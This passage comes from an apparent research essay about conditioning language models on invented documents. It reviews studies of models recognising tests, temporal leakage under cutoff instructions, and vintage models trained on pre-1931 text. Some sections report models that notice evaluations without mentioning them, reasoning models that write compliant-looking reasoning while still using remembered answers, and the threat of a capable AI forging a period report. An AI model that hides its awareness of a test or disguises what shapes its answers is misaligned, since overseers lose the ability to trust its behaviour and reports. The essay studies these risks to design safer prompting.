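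The user should also repeat the test as the report grows. If the probability of an AI author rises from 5 per cent after the title page to 60 per cent after page ten, the model is probably reacting to its own writing, and a shorter report would be safer.

### The trials with future newspapers

In 2022, Hubinger and colleagues tried a test of this kind on GPT-3.5 models. They gave text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked it whether each excerpt was authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year.

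The results were inconsistent, though. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it when the date was 2100. It accepted a story about Democratic success in the midterm elections even in odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms, and a story about snow in New York dated July. Hubinger and colleagues said they only "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They had also removed from their paper an example in which a future date seemed to improve the answer to the running request, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

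These trials give some reason to worry about future dates, but the model had been trained further after pretraining, and it missed clues that most newspaper readers would catch. Its verdicts may have had little to do with how it would continue the articles. The trials also don't show whether it would have accepted a genuine article from the future.

A user can test whether a model rejects invented reports because of their late dates or because of something in the text. They can show the model genuine reports published after its known training cutoff, alongside invented ones with the same dates. If the model rejects both, the late dates are the problem, and more convincing invented reports won't help. If it accepts the genuine reports and rejects the invented ones, something in the invented text shows that they are fake.

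### Training a classifier to find prompts

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish prompts from real documents. The user would then give the predictor only the prompts that the discriminator classifies as real. The genuine and invented reports from after the cutoff would be suitable for training the discriminator, with some set aside to test it.

The discriminator has to be at least as good as the predictor at spotting forged prompts. Otherwise, filtering may only select forgeries that fool the discriminator. If the discriminator wrongly accepts 1 per cent of forgeries and a user generates 1,000 invented news stories, about ten will pass. Those ten are useful only if the predictor also accepts them as real.

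Two measures of realism can rank models differently. In the *Chronologic* tests of period writing, Underwood and colleagues compared Kimi K3, a modern model, with Talkie-1930, a base model pretrained on text from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The estimated dates of Kimi K3's text were off by an average of 6.6 years, compared with 30.2 years for Talkie-1930's. But Talkie-1930 scored higher on a separate measure called "human authenticity", 32.6 against 24.0.

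The discriminator may also learn to recognise who wrote the forgeries. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations that various models had taken part in. Which model wrote the responses explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in the scores, and all six judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with newly generated ones didn't remove the effect. If one model writes all the invented news stories, the discriminator might learn that model's style instead of the difference between a prompt and a document. The user can reduce this risk by having several people and models write the stories and testing the discriminator on stories by a writer not included in its training data.

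Hubinger and colleagues also describe a way to use a discriminator without writing the evidence. The user conditions on the discriminator having labeled a picture as containing a dog, rather than showing the model an invented picture of one. In the running example, the condition might be that a discriminator has labeled the report as genuine work from 2028. This avoids accidental contradictions in invented documents, but the model still has to treat the discriminator's label as a real observation.

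### How often models recognise tests

Most of the recent evidence concerns tests of AI assistants. Researchers worry that an assistant will behave better during a safety test than in ordinary use, so they measure whether it can tell the two apart.

Li and colleagues assembled 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and had 12 models judge whether each was a test. They measured success by the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

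This shows that capable models often notice when somebody has constructed a situation for them. But the study compares two kinds of prompt, since real conversations with an assistant also begin with one. The proposal depends on whether models can distinguish a prompt from a document that wasn't written for a model. That distinction could be easier to make, because the two differ in more ways, or harder, because the user is trying to imitate a real document.

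A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated test questions from real users' messages with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. The probe's classifications also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. A user who only checks the output for remarks such as "this seems to be a hypothetical" would miss most cases.

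Probes on some layers did worse than chance, so picking the best layer makes the method look better than it is. The test questions came from standard collections on subjects such as mathematics and honesty, and the probes may have partly detected how these differ from everyday messages in topic and style.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether assistants notice when someone else has written part of their response. The researchers asked models to choose between options such as independent and blockbuster games, then inserted reasoning or answers that favoured the option the model usually rejects. When asked whether the inserted text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said no in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the type of insertion. It never denied writing text that was its own. When the researchers tried harder to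 elicit the ability, it detected 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning.

In 28 per cent of trials in which the researchers invented a complete earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 also went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. If a predictor behaved similarly, the invented news stories might lose their influence partway through a report, even though the model still correctly identified their author and date. The user can check for this by seeing whether the shortage affects the last page as much as the first.

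Some of this recognition comes from superficial clues. In longer tasks, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting marks in messages from another model. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the marks as evidence that the text wasn't its own, and removing them substantially changed the results. Before changing anything else in an invented document, it is worth checking that its formatting matches the model's training text.

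### Which results apply to plain predictors

The training that turns a plain predictor into an assistant seems to matter most for the model's ability to recognise its own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compared the assistant and base versions of a small Llama model on four sets of text. The assistant distinguished its own writing from a human's 52 to 66 per cent of the time, and the base model 48.5 to 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing. When the researchers made all the texts the same length, the assistant largely lost its ability to tell its writing from that of other AI assistants. It may have been recognising the general style of an assistant more than its own.

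Other studies found little self-recognition even in assistants. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found that ten leading models had no consistent ability to recognize their own answers. They tended to choose the answer they rated best, regardless of its source. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did about as well as chance when asked which of ten models had written a text.

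A model may still respond differently to its own text even when it can't identify that text on request. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely models spread their probability over possible next words. Assistants were much more certain when continuing their own responses than when continuing another model's. The base version of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, showed essentially no such difference. The difference appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, at first only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later training extended it to other text.

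This helps the proposal because a base model seems less likely to treat a half-finished report as its own. But the base models in these studies are much weaker than a predictor that could write the report, and among assistant models the effect grew with model size and was absent in the smallest. Future pretraining data will also contain more text written by AI models, possibly including earlier versions of the predictor, and a base model could learn from it what such text looks like.

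Sampling temperature also affects base models. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a Llama base model became steadily more certain as it wrote at a low temperature, where it usually picks the most likely words. Its certainty stayed about the same at a temperature of 1, where it picks words in proportion to their probabilities. Low-temperature text contains fewer unlikely words than the model's probabilities imply, so it could be a clue that a machine is writing. A temperature of 1 is therefore better for a long report, even though it produces more odd sentences.

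The ability to recognise artificial prompts seems to begin before fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish tests from real messages using the internal states of two OLMo 3 base models, though less well than after fine-tuning. Many other studies leave out base models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), for example, covers 15 models of very different sizes, all trained to follow instructions.

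A user should therefore expect a base model to distinguish some prompts from ordinary text, even if it can't recognise its own writing or answer questions about the prompts or its writing. Probes suit this case because they don't require the model to answer anything. The user could train one on genuine and invented reports from just after the cutoff, then apply it to the pages dated 2028. If the probe classes them with the invented reports, the user still has to find out whether the model continues them as if they were real. The user could test this by changing a single fact, such as how long the chip shortage lasted, and seeing whether the experiments in the predicted report change to match.

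## Checking whether the model keeps later knowledge out

A model can treat a report as dated 2015 and still include information that nobody had until later, an error called temporal leakage. This mainly affects requests about the past. If a model's training data end in 2026, they contain no information about 2028 that could leak. To write a report from 2015, though, the model has to leave out eleven years of research.

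Most of the evidence comes from finance and forecasting. Testing a language model's share price predictions on past years, which investors call a backtest, is faster than waiting for new prices. But a backtest only works if the model doesn't already have the answers, and a model trained on the internet usually does. Researchers have told models to use only what people knew before a certain date, then checked whether the answers still reflected later information.

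### Facts, consequences and word meanings

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate set of questions for each of three ways later knowledge can enter an answer. They gave the questions to DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, using two wordings of the cutoff instruction. The table shows how often the instruction worked, averaged over models and wordings.

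| What the model has to leave out | Example | Questions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the question asks about | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 675 | 82.5% |
| A new meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010) | 303 | 70.0% |
| The consequences of a later event | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 689 | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the games by a year. A model can avoid mentioning the pandemic and still answer 2021. To answer correctly, it has to work out what the pandemic changed and undo that change.

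The success rates are only a rough guide. For the first and last kinds of question, the model chose between two answers, and Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction made it switch from one to the other. For word meanings, the definition the model gave under the instruction only had to be closer to the old sense than its usual definition was.

The consequences of later events matter most for the running request. A research report rarely has to name the president, but its authors do choose which problems to work on and which methods to try. A model with later knowledge has information about how those choices turned out.

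### Told ignorance and true ignorance

A leak of this kind can make a forecast too accurate even though it may leave no trace in the text. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would be above or below its long-run average. The model was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0 per cent for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40 per cent of the time, though there were only five of them.

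Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, because they would have answered the first group as if the outcomes were missing from their training data, as they really were for the second.

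The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have read. The instruction removed 48 per cent of that advantage overall, 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

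Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were simply harder by looking at human forecasters, whose early predictions scored 0.232 on the first group and 0.243 on the second. That difference of 0.011 is small compared with the models' remaining gap, which averages about 0.07 across the nine models. But the human forecasters had up-to-date news when they made each prediction. A model using only knowledge up to January 2023 would be predicting at most about fifteen months ahead for the first group and about two years or more for the second, so some gap would be reasonable.

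A comparison between two models avoids this problem. The last three months of 2024 fall after the end of GPT-5.1's training data but before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's. On questions about those months, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions about events too recent for either model's training data. DeepSeek-V3.2's lead therefore probably came from having the outcomes in its training data. This is only one pair of models, but each also became abruptly less accurate on questions about events after its own training data ended, which a general rise in difficulty wouldn't explain.

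### Reasoning that looks compliant

The obvious check is to have the model write out its reasoning and look for anything from after the cutoff. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to do the looking. It found no later events in more than 98 per cent of the reasoning, and people who checked a sample of 36 agreed with it 94 per cent of the time. The models still did better on questions whose outcomes they could have read about.

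In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. Its reasoning began with an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, since such ceasefires are rare, but its forecast was 4 per cent. There was no ceasefire. The lower figure might reflect good judgement about that war or a memory of what happened, and the reasoning doesn't show which.

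Models trained to reason at length before answering had slightly cleaner reasoning than the others but leaked more later knowledge. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the gap between the two groups of questions was 0.097 for the three reasoning models and 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models for both following instructions and being right, so they learn to write compliant reasoning that arrives at the remembered answer. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

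Gao and colleagues found the opposite. On their questions about the consequences of later events, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded about 51 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for GPT-4o.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model can deduce the expected date of the Tokyo Olympics by reasoning about its cutoff, because the games normally take place every four years. To make a forecast, it needs the probability that a well-informed person would have given without knowing the outcome, and no simple rule produces that number. Writing a research report is more like forecasting, because the writer has to judge which ideas look promising, and the model can't work out from a calendar how promising an idea looked in 2015.

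### How the wording of the cutoff matters

Ding, Wu and colleagues found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) that models leak less later knowledge when given an explicit ban, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Putting the cutoff before the question also works better than putting it after. The instruction in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) goes further by requiring the model to give the date when each fact it cites first became public, and to leave out any fact it is unsure about.

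These rules help an assistant but work less well for a predictor. A real report from 2015 contains a date line, which is closer to the weaker wording. It wouldn't ban information from after 2015, because nobody had any yet. Such a ban gives the predictor good evidence that somebody wrote the page later, so the wording that best prevents leaks may also make the date less believable.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on the instruction used by Gao and colleagues. In their version, the model writes two short sentences before answering, one stating its cutoff and one summarising relevant earlier facts with their years. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about the consequences of later events.

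| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With the two short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The short sentences helped all three models, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that long reasoning brings up relevant facts from after the cutoff, which then influence the answer.

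These results limit the earlier negative finding, since a model can often leave out the consequences of a later event if the prompt makes it state its cutoff and recall earlier facts first. However, the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the original 19.2 per cent suggests. Asai and colleagues gave the models four options instead of two and left out questions that any of the models got wrong without a cutoff. With the original instruction, GPT-4o avoided the modern answer 56.7 per cent of the time in their version and 14.4 per cent in the original. The fair comparison is between the columns of the table, where GPT-4o gains about 16 percentage points and still gets a third of the questions wrong.

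Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, asking whether each had ever occurred and setting the cutoff zero to nine years before the event. The two sentences raised Llama's average success from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent. But the correct answer is "No" under every cutoff, so a model that answered "No" every time would score 100 per cent. The test can't show whether the prompt also makes a model answer "No" about events from before the cutoff.

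The new prompts also don't overturn the results on forecasting, because Asai and colleagues scored only the final answers to short questions. In one of their examples, a model with a cutoff of 2021 was asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. When told to reason step by step, it wrote that the legislature had passed the law on 9 June 2021, then wrote that its knowledge ended in 2020, and answered no. Their scoring counts this as a success, although the model plainly had the information. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts can't guarantee true forgetting.

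### Training a model to notice later facts

Ding and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They had GPT-5.4 examine answers to dated questions, point out anything from after the cutoff and explain why it broke the rule. They then trained two small Qwen models to write the same kind of criticism. The trained models answered new questions without writing a criticism first.

One task asked for the exact date of an event that happened shortly after the cutoff, which a model should be unable to give. The smaller Qwen model gave the date 76.75 per cent of the time before training and 0.75 per cent afterwards. Training on example answers, without the criticism, only reduced the figure to 35.5 per cent. However, a model can do very well on this task by learning to decline such questions, which a predictor can't do when it has to write a report.

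In the other task, which was closer to writing a report, the models had to list facts about a subject, such as a company, using only information from before the cutoff. The share of leaked facts fell from 21.8 to 14.0 per cent, and accuracy rose from 61.7 to 66.2 per cent. When the criticism covered only whether facts were true, not when people learned them, 22.0 per cent of the facts still leaked. The model evidently needs training on dates in particular, but even then about one fact in seven came from after the cutoff.

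Much larger models listed facts more accurately, scoring 80 to 81 per cent, but leaked a similar share. GPT-5.4 leaked 13.3 per cent of its facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 16.9 per cent. On the questions about dates, GPT-5.4 gave the answer 49.6 per cent of the time when the event came one day after the cutoff, but 7.2 per cent when it came 30 days after. A 2015 report is therefore probably more likely to leak an advance from early 2016 than one from 2025, and a leak of only a few months is also the hardest to notice.

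### Removing names and dates

Some finance researchers hide the names and dates in a document to stop the model from recalling the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. They replaced the names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders, but GPT-4o still identified one transcript as being from the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. It recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the right quarter and year 92 per cent of the time.

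Testing a predictor on old research poses the same difficulty. A model can probably still recognise a well-known project from the equations or results in a 2015 paper, even with the authors and date removed. If it fails to name the paper, it may still have a useful memory of it that another prompt would bring out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how much a forecast benefits from such memories, instead of trying to remove them.

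### Research papers from the wrong year

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the running request. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a date and a field of computer science, and asked for the most notable papers published that year. A paper the model named counted as a leak if it first appeared on or after the date. Across five kinds of prompt, the leakage rate never fell below 38 per cent.

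Telling the models not to use later information raised the rate from 82 to 86 per cent for GPT-4o and from 66 to 81 per cent for Claude. Asking them to check their own lists worked better for Claude and Gemini, whose rates fell to about 40 per cent, but GPT-4o's stayed at 81 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn an important paper's contents much better than its publication date.

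The prompt wording probably inflates these rates. One prompt sets the date to 1 July 2014 and asks for notable papers from 2014, which encourages the model to cover the whole year. A report dated July 2014 would normally cite earlier work, which should cause fewer problems.

Liu and colleagues' test on share prices shows that preventing leaks isn't enough. They asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies a year after the cutoff and counted an answer within 3 per cent of the real price as a leak. A ban on later information cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87 to 7 per cent, but it also raised the average difference between the model's answers and human analysts' forecasts from the time from about $72 to $491. A few absurd guesses could account for much of that average. Even so, the model had stopped giving the remembered price without starting to predict what an informed person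 would have said, which is what a predictor asked for a 2015 report needs to do.

### Anachronism in period prose

Later knowledge can also change how a text describes the world without adding any identifiable fact. Underwood and colleagues give the example of a 1913 description of sunrise on the moon, which is full of rich colours because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. A model trained on such photographs may describe a black sky and stark shadows, which would be wrong for the period even though every word was available in 1913.

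An answer can also have the right content but the wrong emphasis. A medical textbook from 1888 describes the beat of the heart's ventricles as "the real cause" of blood flow. In a modern model's answer, the heart's contraction is the "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. Underwood and colleagues point out that "the real cause" implies a single cause, while "primary driver" leaves room for others.

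In the 2025 study, three experts also judged whether individual answers could have come from a writer in 1914. With prompting alone, they accepted 48 per cent of the answers from GPT-4o-mini and 64 per cent from GPT-4o. After GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on period text, they accepted 80 per cent of its answers.

The experts found this difficult. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and they agreed with each other only 79 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore switched to the side-by-side comparison described earlier. A user who reads a predicted report without a real one from the same year beside it is likely to miss anachronisms.

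Models may be able to help check their own answers. In the later *Chronologic* tests, Underwood and colleagues asked models to choose between their own poorly scoring answers and genuine period answers. Reasoning models picked the genuine answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time. A user could generate several reports and have the model reject those that sound least like the period, but this would be harder than the test because none of the reports would be genuine.

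### A 2015 report that relies on a 2017 method

In 2017, researchers published a method for training AI systems from human preferences. People watch two short video clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the system's reward.

Suppose a user asks for a report dated March 2015 on how to give machines goals that are hard to write down. The predicted report never mentions the 2017 paper. It covers three approaches, lists problems with two of them, and recommends having people compare pairs of clips. Its estimate of how many comparisons a simple task would need is close to the published result.

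The report is suspicious because it picks the approach that later succeeded and gives an estimate that would have been hard to make without trying that approach. A search for names and dates from after March 2015 would find nothing in it. The reasoning might also show no sign of later knowledge, since each step follows from work available at the time. Over so short a gap, the writing style wouldn't reveal later knowledge either.

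One such report doesn't prove a leak, because good researchers sometimes anticipate later work. The user can compare told with true ignorance to find out how often the model does this. They generate 100 reports dated March 2015 and count how many recommend a method that appeared in the next two years. They then do the same with 100 reports dated at the end of the model's training data. The model can't have read about methods that appeared after that date, so the second count shows how often it anticipates research.

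If the counts are 40 and 3, most of the 40 probably come from leakage. The user should repeat this for several research topics, because the advances of 2017 may have been easier to foresee than more recent ones. They also need a model whose training data ended at least two years ago. Training a model only on text from before March 2015 would be a more direct solution, as long as no later text gets into its data.

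The leak is easy to miss because it makes the report better. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy tended to rise with leakage in their tests on encyclopedia subjects and research papers, although their averages for research papers show no clear pattern. This report would have been valuable to a reader in 2015, but a user in 2026 already has the 2017 method and learns nothing new from it.

More seriously, later knowledge can make the user misjudge how well the model predicts. A natural way to test whether a model can predict research is to ask it for reports from past dates and compare them with what researchers later discovered. If later knowledge leaks into those reports, the model will seem to have anticipated two years of progress. The user may then trust its report from 2028, for which it has no later knowledge.

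### A leak is different from an AI author

These studies all measure whether later information affects an answer, but not whether the model is predicting an AI author, which is the danger that an AI-free world is meant to avoid. Either problem can occur without the other.

| Predicted author | Later knowledge gets in | Later knowledge stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A novelist in 2026 imagining a report from 2015 | A researcher in 2015 |
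| AI | A chatbot playing a researcher from 2015 | A capable AI forging a report from 2015 |

If a report meant to be from 2015 relies on a 2017 method, the condition failed to keep out later information. The report may come from any careless author with later knowledge, or from an imperfect prediction of a real 2015 researcher. The leak is also a reason to worry about AI authors, because the model might be equally bad at leaving out the fact that AIs now write research reports. The leaked method could still be harmless and correct.

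A report without leaks is less reassuring than it seems, because a capable AI that wanted to pass as a 2015 researcher would avoid anachronisms. Suppose that before running any tests, the user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the report came from a real 2015 researcher, 20 per cent that it came from a later human, 15 per cent from a chatbot and 5 per cent from a careful AI forger. Suppose also that later humans leak three times in four, chatbots leak four times in five, and real 2015 researchers and forgers never leak. If the report has no leaks, the chance of a real 2015 researcher rises to about 82 per cent, and the combined chance of a chatbot or forger falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. However, the chance of a forger rises from 5 to about 7 per cent, because the test rules out most of the chatbots, which would probably have done little harm, but no forgers.

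## Training only on text from before a cutoff

A model can't leak information that was never in its training data, so developers can train a new model only on old text instead of telling a modern one to ignore what came later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such "vintage" model they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

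Talkie's developers want to find out how well models can forecast, whether they can reach new ideas, and how far the web has shaped what people believe about language models. Duvenaud also hopes to study cultural change, such as how readers understood a law's wording when it was new, according to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*. The developers don't present talkie as a way to avoid predicting an AI author, but it gives a good idea of what the method can do and what its drawbacks are.

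### Finding and dating the text

Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as their cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. They gathered books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used mostly English text because checking old documents requires deep familiarity with the language.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text ends just before the First World War. The text contains 54 billion tokens, nearly 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's library.

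The amount of old text limits how large these models can usefully be. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Talkie had exactly 20, and TypewriterLM reached about 19 by going through its text 2.6 times. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough by the same rule for a model of about 50 billion parameters. They expect that to be enough to match GPT-3.5, the family that Hubinger and colleagues used in their 2022 trials. GPT-3.5 is still far short of what the running request needs.

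Old documents often have the wrong date. The Decoder explains in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* that a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and a library catalogue may list the wrong year. Luo and colleagues found that the catalogue sometimes gave only the year a journal began, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for one from before 1913. They traced two leaked facts, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes like this.

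Ranke-4B is a family of historical models from Zurich. In a forum exchange with vintermann (2025), DGoettlich said that its team drops texts whose publication date is uncertain in the source, and uses the latest date when there are several. This loses some genuine old text but removes many later editions. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a project on classical Chinese, used a language model to sort books by date. This saves a lot of work, but a modern AI then influences what the vintage model learns.

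Developers also have to clean the text. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, publishers' addresses and web links. They report that another vintage model, TimeCapsuleLLM, was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 but still writes "Digitized by Google".

### Reading scanned pages

Almost all text from before 1931 was originally on paper, so developers rely on software that turns pictures of pages into text. This software makes many mistakes. For example, one machine-read copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City".

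Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription errors by training models on two versions of the same old works, one transcribed by conventional software and the other by people. For the same amount of computing, models trained on the software transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Correcting common errors with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent.

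Newer software built on AI models transcribes pages more accurately, but the developers found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. They are building their own system for old documents to avoid this. Until it works, they must choose between text full of errors and cleaner text that a modern AI may have altered.

### The facts that got through

Levine and colleagues built a filter that removes documents containing short runs of words typical of later periods, but it missed some. When they asked an earlier, seven-billion-parameter version of talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was elected in 1932. It also listed several of his laws, although it misdated two 1933 laws to 1935. The larger talkie also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

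Luo and colleagues tried to measure how common such leaks are. They took events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025 and asked several vintage models to explain each one and give its year. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers by two standards. The looser standard required an answer to add something correct to the description in the question. The stricter one also required the right year.

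| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events correct (strict / loose) | Later events correct (strict / loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of examples | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, tuned to answer questions | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

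By the looser standard, talkie's chat version explained events from before its cutoff about sixty times as often as later ones, which suggests that the filter kept out most later history. The strict score of zero is misleading because Levine and colleagues had already found clear leaks. The strict standard requires the right year, so a garbled memory of Roosevelt's laws would fail it. The looser standard can overstate what a model knows, because the question describes the event and the model can sometimes guess a correct detail.

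A low score is also weak evidence when the model recalls little of anything. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing in this test, but by the strict standard it also answered no questions about its own period correctly. Luo and colleagues say their test can't detect leaked attitudes, such as social values from after 1913.

### How surprising the future is to talkie

Another test measures how much probability a model gives to descriptions of later events. For a text of *n* bytes (roughly, characters), the "surprise" in bits per byte is

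surprise = −log₂ P(text) / n.

The score goes up as the text becomes less probable. If a 100-character description's surprise rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the probability the model assigns to it falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

Levine and colleagues measured a model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in three vintage models, while surprise in Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed about level and fell slightly for recent decades. Modern writers described the events of every period, so modern style alone can't explain the rise.

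The rise is good evidence that the cutoff had a large effect on the model, but it can't rule out leaks, because a few leaked facts would hardly change the average for a decade. Luo and colleagues don't consider the measure sufficient by itself.

In their models, surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for decades, so a model with data up to 1913 has much more text about 1880 than about 1912. Talkie shows signs of the same weakness. According to highload.tech, it can describe the Nazis as an antisemitic, authoritarian party but gives their leader as "Hermann Josef von Hitler", born in 1870. Users most need the model to understand the years just before the cutoff, because the predicted history starts from there.

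### What the older data cost

To find out how much ability talkie lost, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. The developers suspect that scanning errors and the choice of subjects in old books explain much of the remaining difference.

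Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models on two standard tests. One has school science questions, and in the other the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either. The table adds some models they didn't test, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Text | Easy science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
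| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 1875 | London, 1800–1875 | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | Victorian Britain | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | English | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several, 1913–1946 | 80 billion tokens | – | – |
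| Finance models | Up to 4 billion | Yearly, 1999–2024 | About 100 billion tokens each | – | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | Web pages | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | Modern mixture | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie is about as good as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters, but part of its disadvantage comes from the test's modern setting. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the test's everyday scenes as if they took place before 1800, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. On the scenes they used, this cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15.0 points (66.2 to 51.2 per cent) to 1.7 points (54.0 to 52.3 per cent). Talkie is still weaker for its size, since Qwen3-4B has less than a third as many parameters, but talkie understands ordinary life better than the modern test suggests.

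Writing a research report takes much more ability than these scores show. The best of them comes from a test for schoolchildren, and none measures whether a model can follow a long technical argument.

### Models with other languages and dates

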